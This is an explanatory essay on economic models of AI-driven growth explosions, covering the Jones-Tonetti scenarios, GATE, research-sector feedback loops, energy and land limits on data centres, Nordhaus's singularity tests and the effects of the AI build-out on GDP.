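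The type of explosion is sensitive to the model's assumptions, as successive versions of the paper show. In slides from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.5. This gave a loop gain of 1.40 and a blow-up date about 178 years away, even with a human share that only shrinks towards zero. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a talk they gave in February, puts infinite income about two centuries away if machines end up doing every task. In March they lowered the elasticity to 0.3, and the explosion with a shrinking human share became steady growth. The results for the next few decades changed little, with income after forty years 19% above trend in the January draft and 13% above in March. All versions are fitted to the same past data, so changing one input mostly forces changes in the others, and the results diverge only in the distant future.

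### Whether machines take over too slowly

The most common objection to these scenarios is that they assume automation that is too slow. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that little in the model is specific to AI. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task, whereas real companies would aim their research at whatever was holding up production, because that would be most profitable. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI. Coey suggests adding digital workers, whose number would grow with investment, as a third input alongside capital and human labour.

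Coey also objects that Jones and Tonetti took their values from decades when AI could do very little. Coey was responding to the January draft. The March version, released 18 days after the criticism, partly answers it by including the computer-industry scenario, but it still uses a single stock of ideas.

The blog Bayesian Investor accepts much of the model but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the model's fastest scenario. It attributes nearly all of the difference to robots. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some jobs for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or calming a patient with dementia at night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any such work that growth requires. The elasticity would then hardly matter, since human labour would no longer be the scarce input.

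The arithmetic supports Bayesian Investor on how much the date matters. With 19% of tasks not yet automated in 2023, automating 1.7% of the remainder each year would take 41 years to halve it, and automating 4% a year would take 17. If robots could do nearly everything by the early 2030s, both rates would be far too low. The evidence for such robots is weaker, because Bayesian Investor relies partly on METR's time horizons, which mostly measure work done on a computer, and assumes the trend extends to physical work.

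Jones's slides give self-driving cars as a counterexample, since they are still spreading more than twenty years after the US defence research agency DARPA held a race for them in 2005. But cars took two decades partly because engineers had to solve driving as a separate problem. A robot that learned new jobs as a person does would not need separate engineering for each one, so the example is persuasive only if general-purpose robots are as hard to build as specialized ones. Jones and Tonetti treat their two sets of values as extremes and expect reality to be a mixture. Treating the slower set as an extreme seems fair, but Bayesian Investor's forecast lies well outside the faster one.

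Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked experts for forecasts and found that they disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Roughly, they disagreed about the elasticity and about which tasks capable AI could do, so faster AI progress would not settle the whole dispute.

### Research sectors that speed one another up

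Jones and Tonetti's model has a single stock of ideas, so it cannot show one field advancing quickly and speeding up progress in others. The 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek has separate research sectors, each of which can make research in the others more productive. Whether growth explodes then depends on the loop gain of the whole network, so an explosion is possible even if growth in each sector would fade out on its own.

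A case with two sectors shows why. Suppose a 1% improvement in software leads, through software research, to a further improvement of 0.9%. Alone, this loop dies out. In the rest of the economy the same figure is 0.4%, so that loop dies out even faster. Now let a 1% improvement in either sector also raise technology in the other by b or c percent. The two together explode if

b × c > (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.4) = 0.06

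Better software might help engineers design chips, for instance, and better chips would let software researchers run more experiments. Links of 0.25 in each direction are enough for an explosion, since their product is 0.0625. The closer software is to exploding by itself, the weaker the links can be.

This helps to explain how 5% automation in other sectors can matter in the simulation that reaches a singularity within six years. The six years begin when AI has fully automated software research, and the model does not predict when that will be. A singularity so soon is possible because software already improves very quickly. With φ at 0.2, the formula for the time to the blow-up, 1/(φ × initial growth rate), gives 250 years for a technology that grows by 2% a year and just over six for one that grows by 80%. A forecast based on software therefore reaches a singularity in a fortieth of the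 time of one based on the whole economy, even if the feedback is no stronger.

The speed also makes the result more sensitive to a minimum generation time, which the model's continuous equations leave out. A minimum of one month hardly affects an explosion that takes two centuries, but it greatly affects the last two years of one that takes six years.

### Investment in computing power

GATE, a 2025 model from the research organization Epoch AI, starts from computing power instead of past automation. Each year, a planner divides output between consumption and several kinds of investment, including chips and research on better chips and software. More chips and better algorithms make larger training runs possible, which let AI do more tasks. The extra output then pays for more chips.

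AI also needs chips to do the work it has learned. A country might have a model that could do every accountant's job but only enough chips to replace a tenth of the accountants. Training determines which tasks machines can do, and the computing power left after training determines how much of that work they do. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines take over a task when they cost less than a worker, and the model has no training threshold.

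Two features of GATE slow growth. Tasks are gross complements, so the ones AI cannot yet do limit the value of the others. Investment also becomes more expensive the faster it grows, because chip factories, power supplies and trained staff take time to expand. If doubling the stock of chips in one year costs twice as much per chip as doubling it in three, the planner may prefer to wait, which also delays the next larger training run and the automation it would allow.

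The result depends heavily on how much computing power an AI needs for full automation, which nobody has measured and GATE's users can set themselves. Raising that requirement a hundredfold adds between six and seven doublings of effective computing power. This delays full automation by about seven years if each doubling takes a year, and by about twenty if rising costs stretch each doubling to three years. GATE's planner also knows what future automation will be worth. Real investors don't, so they may spend much less in the early years than the planner does.

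### How fast research gets harder

The ratio λ/β measures the returns to research effort relative to research difficulty. Economists estimate it by dividing the growth rate of technology by that of research effort. If effort grows by 4% a year and technology by a steady 1.3%, the ratio is about a third. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020) implies this value for the whole US economy, and Jones and Tonetti also use it, setting λ to 1 and β to 3.

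Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu (2024) raise the estimate to 0.6 by correcting for the falling quality of researchers as research expanded. In the example above, if falling quality cut the growth of effective effort from 4% to 2.2%, the same technological progress would imply a ratio of about 0.6.

For software, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) find a ratio above one, which is enough for an explosion on a fixed stock of computers if AI does all the research. However, software companies were also buying far more computing power during the years the data cover. If larger experiments produced much of the progress, the estimate overstates the researchers' contribution, and many AI researchers sharing the same computers would achieve less than it suggests.

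These values have very different implications once machines do all the research. In a Cobb-Douglas economy with a constant population, the condition for a Type II explosion becomes

capital's share of income > 1 − λ/β

| λ/β | Capital's share must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 67% |
| 3/5 | 40% |
| above 1 | no minimum |

Jones and Tonetti put capital's share of US business income at 42% in 2023. Given Ekerdt and Wu's estimate, that share would make automating research alone just enough for an explosion, even with people still doing much of the production. But the margin is so small that, with λ at 1 and technology initially growing by 1% a year, the blow-up date would be more than 1,700 years away. If tasks in production are gross complements, capital's share could also fall as machines became abundant, in which case the explosion would never happen.

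In Jones and Tonetti's approximation of the loop gain, λ/β does not appear. If research is easier than they assume, the same past effort must have produced more ideas, but each idea must have improved machines by less, so the two changes roughly cancel out. A better estimate of λ/β would therefore do little to settle the argument over their scenarios, which depend on the pace of automation and the elasticity between tasks. The ratio matters much more for Davidson and colleagues' results, because its value in each sector determines how strongly that sector responds to the others.

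### Infinite dates without land or energy

Jones and Tonetti's model includes capital, labour and ideas, but no input in fixed supply. Davidson and colleagues' model and GATE also omit land and energy as limits on output. Readers on both sides of the argument have noticed this omission. Conversable Economist says that AI will not create more land or natural resources, and Bayesian Investor expects limits on energy to matter once robots remove the limits on labour.

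Something outside such a model must slow growth by the blow-up date at the latest. For Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario in the March paper, the first limit would probably be the time needed to build factories. On a hyperbola with the same starting growth and loop gain, the doubling time of output falls to one year when output is about 14 times its starting level, some 16 months before the blow-up date. If factories cannot double output in less than a year, growth leaves the Type II path while energy use is still far below the level at which waste heat would warm the planet by 6°C.

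The scenario that settles at 19% a year has no blow-up date, but it cannot last either. With population growing by 1%, total output would grow by about 20% a year. If energy use kept pace, it would rise from today's level to that waste-heat threshold in about 31 years.

Resources could also limit growth much earlier, by the same reasoning Jones and Tonetti apply to tasks. Suppose land, energy and other natural resources earn 3% of income, close to the recent global share, and their elasticity of substitution with everything else is 0.3, the value the March paper uses between tasks. Under the ceiling formula, output could then rise to only 4.5 times its starting level. In the fastest March scenario, total output reaches that level in about 2040, roughly two decades before income is projected to become infinite. With an elasticity of 0.8, the ceiling would be more than a million times the starting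 level, and building time would matter far more.

Technology that saves land and energy would raise either ceiling, but none of these simulations includes an estimate of how fast such technology could improve in an automated economy.

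## Power, land and growth in the AI build-out so far

AI is a clear case of a technology whose energy efficiency is improving very fast. According to the IEA, better chips and software have recently cut the energy needed for a given AI task at least tenfold a year. Even so, AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, because people used AI more often and for heavier work. Making a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. In the equation Y = ZW, Z rose very quickly for AI tasks, but companies still used more W.

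### How much power AI uses

Data centres of all kinds used 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025. Their use rose by about 70 terawatt-hours that year, roughly 8% of the growth in world electricity use. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts that total electricity use will grow by 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, up from 3% in 2025. The IEA attributes this growth to industry, appliances, electric vehicles, air conditioning and heat pumps as well as data centres, though the start of a growth explosion might also look like this.

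The largest sites now need as much power as a city. San Diego, for example, uses about 800 megawatts (MW) on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW for its computers. Colossus 2, the largest in September, has about 946 MW. About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two is uncertain.

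Much larger totals may follow. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that companies will complete 183,000 MW of data centres in the United States by 2032. The table compares these figures with world energy use and with the waste heat that would warm Earth by 6°C.

| | Power (MW) | Share of present world energy use |
|---|---|---|
| Largest AI data centre, November 2026 | 1,037 | 0.005% |
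| All data centres, average in 2025 | 55,000 | 0.3% |
| Projected US build-out by 2032 | 183,000 | 0.9% |
| World energy use | 20 million | 100% |
| Energy use that warms Earth by 6°C | 10 billion | 52,000% |

The first three rows cover only electricity. Counting the fuel that power plants burn to make it could double or triple their shares, but they would still be tiny.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued, one site would use as much power as the whole world does now in about 12 years, and would pass the 6°C threshold in under 20 years. Current plans imply slower growth. The largest site Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028, which means a doubling time of about 16 months. A larger project could still overtake it, since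 the biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years.

The forecasts for total power use are hard to reconcile. If the 183,000 MW in Van Nieuwerburgh's projection ran at 60% of capacity, US data centres would use about 960 TWh a year in 2032, while the IEA expects data centres worldwide to use 950 TWh in 2030. Either growth will speed up sharply after 2030, which the IEA considers possible, or many of the planned sites will open late or not at all.

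### Delays and ceilings

Equipment shortages and the need for permission to connect to the grid currently hold back data centres. The IEA describes slow grid connections, a shortage of gas turbines after orders rose by 70% in 2025, and strained supplies of transformers and power electronics. It expects a shortage of memory chips for AI processors to last until at least the end of 2027.

Some US developers are trying to avoid the wait for a grid connection by building gas-fired power plants on site. These plants need 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses, because the supply has to be reliable and AI computers can change their power use by more than half within a second. The extra capacity adds to the shortage of turbines. Satellite images show that only about a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building.

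A bottleneck can slow growth in two ways. If every new site waits four extra years for a grid connection, capacity reaches each level four years late but can keep doubling at the same pace. If grid companies can connect only a fixed amount each year, growth becomes linear. For example, if data centres start with 100,000 MW of capacity and add 20,000 MW a year, capacity grows by 20% in the first year but by only 10% in the sixth.

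Investment can solve either problem. Manufacturers can build more turbine factories, and grid companies can train more crews and lay more lines, but nobody can increase the sunlight that reaches Earth. The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030, or about 25% a year, half the 2025 growth rate. It considers faster growth before 2030 less likely because of the bottlenecks, but thinks it is possible afterwards as investment removes them.

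Construction delays can still affect which type of explosion is possible. If each round of AI progress needs a bigger data centre, the time to build and connect it adds to the generation time, and any fixed minimum would rule out a Type II explosion through that loop. A loop that improves software on existing computers would avoid this delay.

Share prices also suggest that investors expect energy constraints to delay the AI build-out rather than cap it. The IEA finds that AI has not raised the value of energy companies in general since the launch of ChatGPT, because its energy demand is too small. The share prices of companies that make gas turbines and electrical equipment, however, have become much more closely linked to AI. If investors expected energy itself to become scarce, they should have bid up energy companies too. But investors who do not expect explosive growth would not anticipate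 the shortages it might cause.

Electricity prices are harder to interpret. Suppose a local grid costs $100 million a year to run and delivers a billion kilowatt-hours, so customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour for the grid. A data centre that buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours lowers this charge to 8 cents if the grid has spare capacity. If the data centre needs new lines that cost $50 million a year, the charge rises to 12 cents. The IEA concludes that data centres can raise or lower prices, depending on spare capacity and on how regulators divide the costs. It adds that developers often request larger connections than they use at first, so a grid company may build for demand that arrives years later or not at all. Such a local price rise is weak evidence of a resource limit, which would appear as a lasting rise in the resource share across the whole economy.

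### Land, local opposition and orbit

Data centres need only a small share of the world's land. By 2027, according to the IEA, a single rack of AI servers the size of a large refrigerator could need as much power at its peak as 65 households. Generating the power takes more space. Solar panels that turn a fifth of the light into electricity would have to cover about 1,400 square kilometres to supply all the data centres of 2025, which is slightly less than the area of Greater London and about 0.001% of the world's habitable land.

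Suitable land is much scarcer. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks access to reliable power, transmission lines and good sites matters as much to AI's expansion as better models and chips. The IEA reports that applications to build data centres are straining planning systems and that communities increasingly oppose the centres. Water for cooling can also run short in dry regions even when others have plenty.

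A planning refusal or a local moratorium blocks construction in one place, but the developer can look for another. If this happened in enough places, opposition could limit growth for as long as voters wanted, much as people's choices slowed population growth.

Some companies hope to avoid the grid and local opposition by putting data centres in orbit. An orbital site with New Carlisle's computing power would need large radiators and about 2.5 square kilometres of solar panels, assuming the panels turned 30% of sunlight into electricity. It would still need the same scarce memory chips, and rocket launches would become a new bottleneck. Moving to orbit could eventually help with waste heat, but data centres now produce so little of the world's waste heat that the only reason to move is to avoid delays on the ground.

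### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to use economic statistics to look for an approaching growth explosion. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017 draft, published in a journal in 2021) starts from the point that an economy needs labour, energy and materials as well as information. If information can easily replace these other inputs in production, cheaper computing can make growth rise without limit. If information can replace other goods only in consumption, growth rises no higher than the growth rate of the information sector.

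The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* lists the six signs in the 2021 paper:

- Capital becomes a gross substitute for labour.
- Productivity growth rises.
- Capital receives a growing share of income.
- The capital stock grows faster than output, perhaps at an accelerating pace.
- Computers and software make up a growing share of capital.
- Official statistics miss a growing part of productivity growth.

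Nordhaus also tested substitution in consumption, using 89 categories of US consumer spending since 1929. If cheap goods easily replaced expensive ones, the categories with the fastest-falling prices should have taken a rising share of spending. In general, they lost share. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum summary, interprets this as not before 2100.

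Trammell and Korinek report that extending the tests to 2025 does not change the conclusion. Capital and labour are still gross complements, growth is not rising, and computers are not rapidly taking over the capital stock. Capital's share of income has risen only modestly, and other causes can easily explain the increase. They also find little evidence that an explosion is beginning in the supply chains for robots and computers.

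The test based on the ratio of capital to output may point in the wrong direction, because in the automated economy where Y = AK, that ratio is 1/A, which falls as machines improve. The Stanford lab therefore leaves it out. The lab also drops two other tests because they are hard to measure, keeps three and adds nine, for a total of twelve indicators. In July 2026 it rated two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and found no decisive evidence overall.

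The two strong ratings, for capital's share of income and for the share of software and research in business assets, are less impressive than they sound. Both shares have been rising for years, and the lab compares each indicator with simulations that hold its trend flat after 2010, so a series that keeps rising at its old pace can eventually count as strong evidence. The ratings for output growth and productivity growth, both of which an explosion must eventually raise, are neutral.

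The most direct measure of machines building machines is the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, including at suppliers and their suppliers. This share would be 100% if machines could reproduce themselves without people. The lab estimates that it has been flat or falling slightly, so this evidence is also neutral.

### What the build-out adds to GDP

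AI can raise GDP through spending on data centres well before it makes anyone more productive. *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (Furman 2026) estimates that spending on data centres and their equipment is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US GDP. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to simulate the economy without the boom, and found that the build-out had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend more, brought the total to about 0.6%.

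The effect on US output is small mainly because the United States imports most of the equipment. Spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imports. Those imports add to output in the countries that make them, so the boom must have added more to world output than the US figure suggests. Furman also warns in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve's model tends to produce small effects and may understate them.

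Some estimates are larger because they measure something different. *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports an earlier calculation by Furman that simply subtracted data centres and information technology from growth in early 2025. Without the boom, interest rates would probably have been lower and companies would have invested more in other things. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports Federal Reserve economists' estimate that AI spending contributed 0.73 percentage points to the 2.1% annualized growth in the first quarter of 2026, while net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.45 points.

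Official figures may also miss some output. Juniewicz, Carey and colleagues (2026), in *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics*, argue that the statistics leave out most of the income that chip designer Nvidia generates in the United States. They find that this has lowered measured growth by about 0.3 percentage points, and that the gap could reach two points by 2028. Even a two-point correction would reflect a boom in one industry rather than a growth explosion.

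Effects on productivity are even smaller. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent rise in US productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI.

Money may limit the build-out before energy does. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 1,000 MW site costs about $41 billion. At that price, data centres that used as much power as the whole world does now would cost about $820 trillion, several times the world's annual output. Spending on the build-out is already 2.5% of US GDP, and five doublings of that share would bring it to 80%. To grow much further, the build-out would have to make the rest of the economy grow faster or become far cheaper itself.

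### An explosion that starts in research

Trammell and Korinek point out that a lack of acceleration in economic statistics cannot rule out an explosion that begins with automated research. People who expect such an explosion think AI systems will improve one another inside a few companies before they change the wider economy, so ordinary economic data would give very little warning.

The strength of this reply depends on the kind of explosion. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to an explosion in the next few years. If it would come from machines building machines, and there is a 70% chance that the statistics would already show signs of it, the absence of signs should lower the estimate to about 3%. If it would start in research, with only a 10% chance of visible signs by now, the estimate should fall only to about 9%. The absence of signs doesn't support the forecast in either case. Evidence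 for it has to come from AI research itself, for example from measures of how much of the work AI does and how long each round of improvement takes.

Interest rates are a partial exception because they depend on what people expect. People who expected to be far richer soon would have less reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates. In July 2026, the Stanford lab changed its rating of long-term real interest rates to mild evidence, from neutral in an earlier version of its tracker. Furman's analysis suggests a more ordinary cause, that the data-centre and stock-market booms are pushing rates up by adding demand to an economy already at full employment.
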